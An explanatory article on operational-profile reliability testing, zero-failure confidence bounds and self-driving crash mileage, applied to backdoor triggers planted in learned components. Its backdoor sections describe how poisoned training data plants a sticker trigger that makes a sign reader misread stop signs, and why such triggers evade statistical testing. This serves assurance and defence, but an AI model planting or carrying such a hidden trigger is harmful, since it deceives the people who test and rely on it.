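# Operational-Profile Reliability Testing and Planted Backdoor Triggers

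## What are an operational profile and a backdoor trigger?

Operational-profile reliability testing estimates how often a system will fail in use. Testers draw inputs at random, with the same frequencies as in real service, run the system on them and count the failures. Engineers developed the method for conventional software, including software in telephone networks and spacecraft. Researchers have since applied it to learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that reads road signs.

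A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a learned component. It stays dormant until the input meets a secret condition, called the trigger. An attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary use, so a tester who samples ordinary use will almost never encounter it. A buyer may therefore wonder how much evidence about tampering even an excellent test record provides.

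### The operational profile

The method takes the term "operational profile" from John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines it as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used", intended to direct development and testing effort towards the functions people use most. The simplest profile lists the things a system has to do and the probability of each. Musa (1999) gave the example of a system that forwards telephone calls. An answered voice call with no pager involved has probability 0.18, the same call unanswered has 0.17, a fax has 0.15, and the rest of the list brings the total to 1.

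Now take a car with a camera and a neural network that reads road signs. Its profile might look like this (the figures are invented):

| What the camera meets | Share of all signs met |
|---|---|
| Speed-limit sign, clear view | 0.46 |
| Warning sign, clear view | 0.27 |
| Stop sign, clear view | 0.14 |
| Any unobstructed sign in rain, snow or glare | 0.10 |
| Any sign partly covered by dirt, leaves or stickers | 0.03 |

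A stop sign with one particular sticker on it belongs in the last row, and nobody compiling the table would think to give it its own row.

A table this coarse only summarizes the profile. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) defines the profile exactly, as a probability distribution P over the whole input domain, so every possible input has its own probability of occurring. The paper concedes that a point-by-point profile is far too detailed to obtain in many applications. For camera images, writing one down would be impossible. But a tester can sample from P without writing it down. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) points out that where similar products are already in service, testers can record real use and replay it, as they can with logged driving miles for a car.

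An operational profile describes how a component is used, so the same component can have several profiles. Strigini and Littlewood mention operating systems, whose profiles vary so much that different users experience very different reliability. Similarly, a sign reader used in snowy northern winters would fail at a different rate from an identical copy used in a desert town.

### Failures, demands and oracles

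A failure is any discrepancy between a component's output and its requirements. Ordinary software is deterministic. A National Academies chapter on software reliability notes that the same inputs produce the same result every time and that programs do not wear out as hardware does. A sign reader that misreads a certain image will misread it again tomorrow unless its software changes. Strigini and Littlewood still describe failure in terms of probability because nobody knows which inputs in the vast input space cause failures or which inputs will come up next.

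The failure rate under the profile, p, follows from the definition of P. It is the total probability of all the failing inputs:

p = Σ P(x), summed over every input x on which the component fails.

Suppose the reader gets 1 in 10,000 clear signs wrong, 1 in 500 of those in bad weather, and 1 in 100 of those partly covered. Weighting by the table gives 0.87 × 0.0001 + 0.10 × 0.002 + 0.03 × 0.01, or roughly 6 failures in 10,000 signs. About half of them come from the covered signs, which make up only 3 per cent of the input. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, do something similar on a much finer grid. They cut a classifier's input space into small cells, estimate how robust its answers are within each cell, and combine the cells according to the profile. Their result is a probability of misclassification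 per input. (In real testing nobody knows the error rates beforehand, and getting from a record of tests to an estimate of p takes statistics.)

The unit for measuring failures depends on how a system operates. The natural measure for a system that acts only when called on, such as the protection system of an industrial plant, is the probability of failure per demand. For a controller that runs all the time, engineers usually prefer a rate per hour. A sign reader's mistakes could be measured per sign, since each sign is a demand, or per mile, since the car's owner thinks in miles. At two signs a mile, the invented sign reader above would make about one mistake every 850 miles.

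For the car, one approach to one sign counts as one demand. The camera takes many frames of the same sign as the car approaches, and they are nearly alike, so thirty correct frames are much weaker evidence than thirty independent successes. Strigini and Littlewood handle correlated inputs of this sort by treating the whole sequence as a single input case.

Testing also needs a way to decide whether each answer was right, which testers call the test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck, since without one a person has to judge every output. For the sign reader, the oracle might be a person labelling recordings or a surveyed map of where the signs stand. Oracles sometimes pass wrong answers and reject right ones. The choice of oracle can also affect whether testing catches a backdoor. If a stickered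 stop sign appeared in the recordings, a person would notice at once that the reader had taken it for a speed limit sign. Comparing the reader's answers with a second network's would not reveal the error if both networks had learned from the same tampered data.

### Finding faults and measuring reliability

People test software either to find faults so that programmers can remove them, which Frankl and colleagues call debug testing, or to measure how often it fails in use. Debug testing tries extreme values and odd combinations of inputs. Measuring the failure rate requires operational testing, which draws inputs from the operational profile P. Frankl and colleagues stress that a sample drawn in any other way has no necessary relation to the failure rate in operation, however many bugs it reveals.

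By design, operational testing gives little weight to inputs that seldom occur. Strigini and Littlewood define the "size" of a fault as the probability that it causes a failure on a randomly chosen test case. Sizes vary enormously. Strigini and Littlewood cite a study of field data by E. N. Adams of IBM, who found that about 30 per cent of the faults in the systems he examined would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Finding such faults can take a lot of work without making users any better off. Random tests from the profile find a fault with a probability that matches its size, so they tend to find the large ones first. This approach has some practical support, as AT&T reported a tenfold reduction in customer-reported problems from a programme that included operational testing.

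Deliberate search can still be useful. Frankl and colleagues analyze the simplest case, a program with a single region of failing inputs. For the same number of tests, debug testing delivers better reliability on average than operational testing if and only if each of its tests is more likely to hit that region than an input in ordinary use is. When the region is very small, a well-aimed search may be the only practical way to find it.

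They also note that their definition of an important bug considers only how often it causes failures, not how bad the consequences are. Discounting rare inputs also assumes that inputs arrive without regard to where the faults are. That is reasonable for rain, glare and mud, but not when someone who knows of a fault can choose the input.

### Backdoors and triggers

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained networks on photographs of American stop, speed-limit and warning signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a certain sticker. The researchers tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. A car relying on such a network might drive through a junction without stopping.

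Gu and colleagues formally describe the trigger as a yes-or-no property of the input that the attacker picks and keeps secret. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), treats "trojan" as roughly interchangeable with "backdoor". In its glossary entry for trojans, it writes that the trigger "must be rare in the normal operating environment". Otherwise the component would misbehave during normal work and its users would grow suspicious.

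Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate, s, is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the backdoor does what the attacker wants. Clean performance is the model's score on ordinary test inputs without the trigger. The attacker needs both to be high. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the customer does not fully trust the supplier, so it tests the model on a private set of examples that the attacker never sees and accepts the model only if its accuracy reaches some threshold. Gu and colleagues' network, which had a yellow square sticker as the trigger, misread nine in ten stop signs with the sticker, while its average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point.

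To explain how one network can hold both behaviours, Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one that classifies signs and one that detects the sticker, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. An attacker usually cannot add a second network because the customer has specified the architecture, so the attacker has to find weights that make the one permitted network do both jobs.

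The best-known way to get such weights is to poison the training data. For the road signs, Gu and colleagues copied training photographs, pasted the sticker onto the sign at the right scale, changed the label to the one they wanted and added the copies to the training set. Ordinary training on that set then produced the backdoor.

A malicious trainer has more freedom because it can also alter the training settings. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor, then quietly sells a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers which last digits of the requested amount to change so that the loan is always approved. The bank can easily check accuracy on held-out applications, but such checks miss behaviour on inputs that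 are rare in the data.

An attacker can also set or edit the weights directly and pass on the finished model. This is a concern for anyone who downloads a pre-trained network and adapts it, as many developers do to save the cost of training from scratch.

However the backdoor got in, the reader has two failure rates. The first, p, is how often it fails in normal driving, averaged over everything the car ordinarily meets. The second, s, is how often it fails when someone has put the sticker on a stop sign. A reader with a p of 6 in 10,000 might have an s of 0.9 or might contain no backdoor at all.

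### Planted triggers and adversarial examples

Stickers can also fool a network that nobody has tampered with. NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Gu and colleagues mention earlier work on adversarial stickers, whose patterns are designed to make an unaltered network misread a stop sign. On the street, such a sticker could look much like a backdoor trigger.

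A backdoor differs from an adversarial example in where the weakness comes from. Someone attacking a network with no backdoor has to find a pattern that happens to work, and that pattern may be conspicuous. Someone planting a backdoor picks the pattern first and trains the network to respond to it, so the trigger can be as plain as a yellow square sticker. Planting a backdoor requires more access, because NIST notes that the attacker must interfere with both the training and the input in use, whereas an adversarial example requires only changing the input.

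Goldwasser and colleagues add that anyone may stumble on a natural adversarial example, but exploiting the backdoors they construct requires a secret key. A sticker would make a poor key because a single photograph of the attack could reveal it. Their backdoors can also work with a far smaller change to the input. For an input of d numbers, they put the change at about √d for natural adversarial examples and about d^ε for their backdoors, where ε is a small positive number. If d is a million and ε is 0.1, these are 1,000 and roughly 4, ignoring constants.

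Removing a network's natural weaknesses would not remove a planted one. Gu and colleagues expected this, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and act on them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can take a training method that yields no adversarial examples and return a model in which every input has a close neighbour that flips the model's answer, yet no efficient test can tell that model from an honest one. Those neighbours are adversarial examples by NIST's definition, so backdoor triggers and adversarial examples overlap, and they can be distinguished only by how the weakness got into the model. The attacker chooses how rarely ordinary driving will meet a planted trigger, whereas for an accidental weakness that is a matter of luck.

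## How does a record of tests become a failure rate?

Suppose a car maker tests its sign reader on 30,000 signs sampled from the operational profile, and the reader gets every one right. Its failure rate p could still be above zero, since a reader that misreads one sign in a million would nearly always pass the same test. But p is unlikely to be large. Statisticians quantify this by calculating how high p could be before 30,000 correct readings in a row became implausible.

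### A run with no failures

Each sign causes a failure with probability p, so the reader gets it right with probability 1 − p. If the signs are independent of one another, these probabilities multiply, and the chance of n signs in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

The higher p is, the smaller this chance. The tester picks a threshold, usually 5 per cent, and works out which p would bring the chance of a clean run down to it:

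(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is almost exactly −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

A tester who wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that p is no higher than some target therefore needs about 3/p tests without a failure. For a target of 1 in 10,000, that is roughly 30,000 tests (29,956 exactly), or 15,000 miles of driving at two signs a mile. At the same confidence, n tests without a failure support the claim that p is at most about 3/n. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent takes about 4.6/p tests, or 46,000 for the same target.

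"95 per cent confidence" describes how rarely the test passes a bad component, not the chance that p is below the target. A reader that fails on exactly 1 sign in 10,000 would get through 30,000 signs without a mistake only one time in twenty, and a worse reader would do so less often. The invented reader from the previous section, with about 6 failures in 10,000 signs, would do so roughly once in 40 million attempts. Even a reader ten times better than the target would fail the test about a quarter of the time, by making at least one mistake in 30,000 signs.

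If one test fails, the tester can still make the same claim but needs more tests to support it. The tester adds the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none and solves for p as before. The bound becomes about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 47,000 signs instead of 30,000.

### What the tester believed beforehand

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued for a different calculation that would directly answer a user's question of how likely the system is to keep working for another t hours. Bayesian statistics can answer it, but the tester has to state beforehand how plausible each possible failure rate is. This starting opinion is called the prior, and the tester updates it using the test results.

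Call the unknown rate λ, in failures per hour. If failures arrive at random at that rate, the chance of surviving t0 hours is e^(−λt0). A tester with no opinion might treat every value of λ as equally plausible. After t0 hours without a failure, the plausibility of each λ is proportional to e^(−λt0), and scaling it so that the total is 1 gives t0·e^(−λt0). The chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt) for each λ. Averaging over all of them gives

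∫ e^(−λt) · t0·e^(−λt0) dλ = t0/(t + t0)

If a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10 failure-free hours is 99 per cent, of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and of another 9,000 is 10 per cent. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester must first observe a billion hours without a failure.

With this prior, there is a 95 per cent probability that λ is below 3/t0, which is the earlier bound with hours in place of tests. Littlewood and Strigini expect the Bayesian and classical answers to differ by at most a factor of ten unless the tester starts with extremely strong beliefs.

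Strong beliefs would shorten the test, but they need some justification. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand has to believe in the million hours more or less from the start. Littlewood and Strigini consider the possible sources of such a belief and find each of them weak. One is the developer's track record. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and the tester had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten leave a one in twelve chance of failure. Another is having separate teams write separate versions of the program, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A third is mathematical proof, but proofs apply to a formal description of the product, which may not match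 the product or the world it works in. Combining all this evidence helps, though in their view not dramatically.

*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) shows how much a small doubt about a safety claim can raise the estimated risk. Suppose 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, and the other 10 per cent have a probability of 1 in 100. Someone boarding a new model knows only that it is certified, so their risk of an accident is about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that the certificate is wrong.

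Safe operation then reduces the doubt. In this example, a thousand flights without an accident would lower the risk to about 1.5 in 10 million, because a model with a 1 in 100 accident rate would almost certainly have crashed by then. But if the bad models had an accident rate of 1 in 100,000, the same thousand flights would hardly change the estimate. Testing is good at catching components that fail often, but it takes much longer to distinguish a component that fails rarely from one that fails very rarely.

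### Rates too low to test

Aviation needs failures to be much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours in civil airliners. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying for a single aircraft. The requirement is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over thirty years, and an airliner has many critical systems.

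In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would have to wait to see even one failure, which is still too few for a decent estimate. They took a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. One copy of the system would run for 1.14 million years before it failed. Ten copies running side by side would take 114,000 years to produce a failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

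Fixing faults as they turn up does not solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed failure data from a command and control system that programmers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, because the faults that caused failures most often had been found early. Butler and Finelli extended a similar trend for an experimental program and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

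Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that handle few inputs and that testers can run quickly. If a system received one input a month in service and each test took a tenth of a second, the million-year wait would shrink to 16 days. This doesn't help with flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs every second. A sign reader is more promising because a tester can replay recorded signs faster than a car meets them. But the tester still has to collect enough different signs and find out what each one meant. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

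Both papers conclude that testing cannot establish rates as low as one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers might well build a system that good, but wouldn't know it until the system had been in service for a very long time. They also mention a more modest standard from the British nuclear industry, whose guidelines didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 clean tests.

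### How many miles for a car?

Road deaths are so rare that the same problem arises with self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to these cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

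That is the best case. A fleet about as safe as human drivers would probably have some fatal crashes, and then the tester has to estimate a rate from a handful of events. To get within 20 per cent of the true rate takes about 96 deaths, and so 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
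|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If a fleet really is 20 per cent safer, the 11 billion miles would have an 80 per cent chance of showing it. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50 per cent.

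Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls their estimate of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly", because nothing limits the fleet to 100 cars. Jones calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would take 14 years. This is a fair criticism of the time estimate, but the number of miles stays the same. It also matters whether those miles come before or after the public starts using the cars.

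Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven about as far as the best case requires. It counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In late October, Sundar Pichai, head of its parent company, Alphabet, put its autonomous mileage at over 300 million, according to a Chinese news item, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

Those miles were not free of failures, however. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and includes crashes that were somebody else's fault:

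| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over 271 million miles, these rates amount to about 180 crashes with injuries for Waymo's cars and about 1,020 for human drivers. For serious injuries and deaths, the figures are about 3 and 58. Three events in that distance give an upper bound of about 0.03 per million miles at 95 per cent confidence, still far below the human rate of 0.21. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a smaller advantage for Waymo in an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

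There is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of streets, but the evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The 275 million miles would be enough only if they included no deaths, and would then show only that the cars were no worse than the human average of 2013.

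### Estimating the rate cell by cell

Crash statistics don't take into account how a car works internally. A tester of a neural network can try to learn more from each example, because two nearly identical images usually have the same correct answer. Zhao and colleagues based their method of cells on this idea.

They begin by measuring how close examples with different correct answers come to each other, and make the cells small enough that everything in a cell should share one answer. Their main example is a set of labelled points on a square, which Siemens had published as a challenge. There they used a grid of 250 by 250 cells. For each cell i they estimate two quantities. One is Op_i, the probability that an input in use falls in that cell, which they obtain by smoothing the data points into a continuous distribution. The other is λ_i, the share of wrong answers in the cell, which they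 obtain by running the network on random points inside it. The probability of misclassification per input is then

p = Σ Op_i · λ_i

This is the same sum as in the sign reader's table, but with 62,500 rows instead of five. It came to 0.0049, while a plain average over the cells, which ignores the profile, was 0.0030. The network made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, and inputs fell there more often than elsewhere.

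Photographs are much harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Zhao and colleagues used a second neural network to compress each image to 8 numbers for handwritten digits and 16 for small colour photographs. They then tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. For the photographs they estimated a misclassification rate of 0.234, nearly three times the network's 0.085 error rate on the ordinary test set. Much of this gap comes from slightly altered copies of the images, which the network often got wrong. The accuracy of this estimate in use depends on whether a real camera produces such alterations as often as the method assumes. Zhao and colleagues also left out the variance for the image experiments, so these estimates have no confidence bound.

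The untested cells are a further difficulty. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough cells to cover, say, 99 per cent of the profile. A cautious tester could then assume that the network always fails in the rest, but this alone adds 0.01 to the estimated failure rate, a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 target. They also suggest giving the untested cells the average error rate of the tested ones. This gives a much lower estimate, but it assumes that the network behaves on rare inputs as it does on common ones, which would be false if the network had a planted trigger.

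In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method and placed it inside a safety case, a structured argument that a whole system is safe enough. They started from the accidents a vehicle could have, worked out how reliable each learned component must be to keep them acceptably rare, and used the cells to check whether the component was that reliable. They tried this on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. They also saw the cells as a source of the prior for a Bayesian calculation, so that a tester counting miles could start with some knowledge of the failure rate.

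### What the figure assumes

All these calculations assume that the system does not change, that the tests are independent and come from the real operational profile, and that the oracle detects failures. In an email that Jones quotes, Strigini concedes that such assumptions are "normally wrong". He still finds the calculation useful as a best-case check, because if the evidence cannot support a claim even under ideal conditions, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

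Software makers often change their products. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards. On a strict view, a new version of the sign reader would start again from zero clean signs. Waymo pools its miles across software and hardware versions because splitting them up would leave too little data for each. The pooled 271 million miles are a reasonable basis for judging the service as a whole, but they are not a test of the software in the cars today. Waymo evaluates each new version separately before release.

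Tests are not independent when they resemble one another, as frames of the same sign do. If each sign appears in thirty frames, 30,000 correct frames cover only 1,000 signs. A tester who counted frames would claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but one who counted signs could claim only a rate below 3 in 1,000. Driving the same few streets every day has a similar effect, though its size is harder to estimate.

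The more failures an oracle misses, the weaker the bound on p. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles. The problem is worse when the oracle always misses the same kind of failure. Zhao and colleagues had no labelled examples for many of their cells, and in those they took the network's own majority answer as correct. They acknowledge that this fails in a region where the network is wrong most of the time. Such a region would get a good score because the network's answers would be checked against its own majority answer. Crash reports are also a limited oracle because they omit every misread sign that did no harm.

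The profile is perhaps the hardest assumption to check, because the conditions that testers left out are also missing from their data. The cities in Waymo's comparison get no appreciable snow, and its human benchmark excludes freeways, where the company had driven few miles. In November 2026 Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that repeated incidents in construction zones had led California regulators to intervene. No one could have predicted this from the low crash rate on city streets. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. Waymo changed its own profile when it moved onto freeways, but an outsider can also change a car's profile by putting a sticker on a sign.

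## Why does a planted trigger leave the measured failure rate unchanged?

Suppose the sign reader has a backdoor that responds to one particular sticker. Call its failure rate on signs without the sticker p₀. A share q of all signs have the sticker, and the reader fails on a fraction s of those. Its failure rate under the profile is then

p = (1 − q) · p₀ + q · s

This is the weighted sum from the sign reader's table, with two rows instead of five. *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) uses the same form for groups of requests to a web service.

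The backdoor adds q · s to the total. Since s is at most 1, this can't be more than q, however reliably the backdoor works. Suppose that when nobody is placing stickers, a car comes across this one by chance once in a trillion miles. At two signs a mile, q is 1 in 2 trillion. If s is 0.9, the backdoor adds 4.5 failures in 10 trillion signs to the invented reader's 6 in 10,000, an increase of less than one part in a billion. A tester who only counted failures would need about 3 × 10²¹ signs to reduce the random error in the measured failure rate to the size of that increase.

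An attacker can make q smaller by attaching conditions to the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes several such triggers from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Some patches worked only on one class of traffic sign, some only in one position on the sign, and some only if they were red. To teach a model the first kind, the researchers also put the patch on other classes of sign during training and kept the correct labels, so that the patch alone would not trigger the backdoor. Each extra condition makes a chance match less likely, but an attacker who knows the conditions can still meet them easily.

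*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar limit in its definition of a backdoor. The backdoored model must differ from the original on the trigger, but may differ on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from the distribution. The chance that n random tests include an input on which the two models disagree is therefore at most nε. If ε is 1 in 2 trillion, the chance for 30,000 tests is at most about 1 in 67 million.

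### What 271 million miles can reveal

A tester who investigates each failure doesn't need to detect a change in the rate. One stop sign misread as a speed-limit sign, with an odd yellow square on it, might be enough to expose the backdoor. But the car has to meet the sticker first. If it does so at random q times per mile on average, its chance of meeting the sticker at least once in m miles is

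1 − e^(−qm)

If a trigger sticker turns up once in a trillion miles, the chance of encountering it at least once in the 271 million miles that Waymo has driven is about 0.03 per cent. A 95 per cent chance would take 3 trillion miles, about 11,000 times as far.

A buyer may want to know how much such a record should reduce a suspicion of tampering. Suppose the buyer starts with a 1 per cent suspicion that the reader contains this backdoor, then learns that it has driven 271 million miles without a failure involving the sticker. Ordinary failures can be left out, because they are about equally likely with or without the backdoor. An honest reader was certain to produce this record. A backdoored one would do so with probability e^(−0.00027), or 0.9997, if the backdoor works every time. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion is now

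0.01 × 0.9997 / (0.01 × 0.9997 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.9997 per cent

The same calculation for other distances gives:

| Miles without a sticker failure | Chance of having met the sticker | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 271 million | 0.03% | 0.9997% |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.99% |
| 1 trillion | 63% | 0.37% |
| 3 trillion | 95% | 0.05% |

A thousand safe flights removed most of the doubt in Strigini's airliner example, but 271 million miles remove almost none here, because a reader with a backdoor would almost certainly have produced the same record as one without a backdoor.

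The record does provide evidence against more common triggers. A sticker that turned up on average once every 50 million miles would have had a 99.6 per cent chance of appearing at least once. But the attacker chose q, and the buyer doesn't know its value.

### One sticker on one sign

The attacker now puts the sticker on a stop sign that 2,000 cars with this reader pass every day. With s at 0.9, about 1,800 of them misread it. In practice the cars would tend to fail or succeed together, because they all see the same sign from similar angles.

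Suppose the whole fleet reads 10 million signs a day and normally misreads about 6,000 of them. The sticker raises the failure rate at that one junction from a small fraction of 1 per cent to 90 per cent, but it raises the fleet's rate only from 6 to 7.8 in 10,000, which an analyst might attribute to a week of bad weather.

The test result was still correct, because the reader still fails on about 6 in 10,000 signs in normal use. But that figure doesn't measure how often the reader fails when somebody attacks the car. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the assumptions for statistical testing in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The first is that the test inputs have the same distribution as the demands in operation, and an attacker deliberately breaks that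 assumption by using a sticker.

Failure rates also change with the profile even without an attack, as with the identical sign readers in snow and desert. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 per cent on another. If four-fifths of a user's questions resembled the easier set and the rest resembled the harder one, the model would get about 84 per cent right. If the proportions were reversed, it would get about 62 per cent right.

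### Carrying a failure rate over to a new profile

Sometimes a tester can limit how much worse the failure rate will get. Suppose the component moves from the profile P to a new profile Q, and no input is more than M times as likely under Q as it was under P. The failure rate under Q is the total probability that Q gives to the failing inputs. Each of those probabilities is at most M times what it was, so the total is too:

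failure rate under Q ≤ M · p

For example, a car might move to a town where bad weather affects 40 per cent of signs instead of 10 per cent, with the same mix of rain, snow and glare. If the share of covered signs stays the same, M is 4. Under the rule, the failure rate is then at most about 24 in 10,000. With the error rates assumed earlier, the actual rate would be about 12 in 10,000. The bound is loose, but the tester can calculate it without knowing which signs cause the failures.

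Bishop and Povyakalo derived a similar rule for the zero-failure bound, with nuclear protection systems in mind. They sort demands into classes, divide each class's share of operation by its share of the tests, and multiply the bound by the largest ratio. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of which come from the rarest class, which supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. If that class grows from 0.2 per cent of demands to 10.2 per cent, the ratio is 51 and the bound rises to about 51 in 1,000, though an exact calculation gives 40 in 1,000. The rule's effect is the same as discarding all but 59 of the tests so that the rest match the new profile.

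Testers can handle ordinary uncertainty about the profile with a little more testing. Adding 300 tests of the rare class, or 10% more tests, would have kept the bound to about 2.2 in 1,000 under the new profile. But the tester has to know which class to add. The sign reader's table has a row for partly covered signs, and 300 more of those would include many covered by leaves or mud but almost certainly none with the attacker's sticker. Pietrantuono and colleagues assume in their method that each group's share of the inputs may change but the mix within the group does not. A sticker attack violates this assumption because it changes the mix within a group. They acknowledge that assumptions of this kind are often chosen for convenience and may be wrong.

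The probability of meeting the sticker rises from 1 in 2 trillion to 1 at the doctored sign, so M is 2 trillion. Multiplying M by the reader's failure rate, p, of 6 in 10,000 gives an upper bound of 1.2 billion on a probability that cannot exceed 1. The bound would be useful only if p were below 1 in 2 trillion. Showing this would take 6 trillion signs without a failure, or 3 trillion miles, which is also the distance needed for a 95 per cent chance of meeting the sticker.

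Some evidence suggests that reliability estimates can stay accurate despite fairly large errors in the profile. According to Pietrantuono and colleagues, Musa found that in 99.4 per cent of the cases he studied, the error in the estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the profile. Other studies they review found that profile errors had a larger effect, including one in which the error in the estimate grew in proportion to the error in the profile. But these studies are about people misjudging ordinary use, and there is no particular reason for such mistakes to fall on the inputs that cause failures, whereas an attacker moves probability onto exactly those inputs.

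### Counting how often the code runs

A tester can also look inside the program. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002) divides a program into segments, which are stretches of code without branches, and counts how often each one runs. The idea is that a change of profile is most dangerous when it makes the program run code that the tests seldom reached.

Bishop assumes that each fault sits in one segment, that it causes failures in proportion to how often the segment runs, and that faults are equally likely in every line. Let segment j contain Lⱼ of the program's L lines, and let it run rⱼ times per test and r′ⱼ times per demand in the new use. His reliability bound then grows on average by the factor

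S = Σ (Lⱼ / L) · (r′ⱼ / rⱼ)

In one example, a program has three segments of ten lines each. One segment always runs, and then the program takes either branch A or branch B. In testing it took branch A 99 per cent of the time and branch B 1 per cent, but in the new use it takes each half the time. The ratios of new to tested execution frequency are 1 for the common segment, about 0.5 for branch A and 50 for branch B, and their average is 17.2. If the tests had divided evenly between the branches, a later switch to 99 and 1 per cent would have given an average of exactly 1. Bishop calls such a test profile "fair" and suggests extra tests of seldom-used code to come closer to it.

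Bishop tried the method on a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. When the tests used mostly central input values and the new profile favoured extreme ones, the factor was 346. When the tests spread the inputs evenly, the factor was at most 1.21 for either of the other profiles he tried. The program had 12 known faults, so he could also calculate how often they would cause failures after a switch between central and evenly spread values. The results stayed within his rescaled bounds. The method is sensible for conventional code, though he tested it on only two programs.

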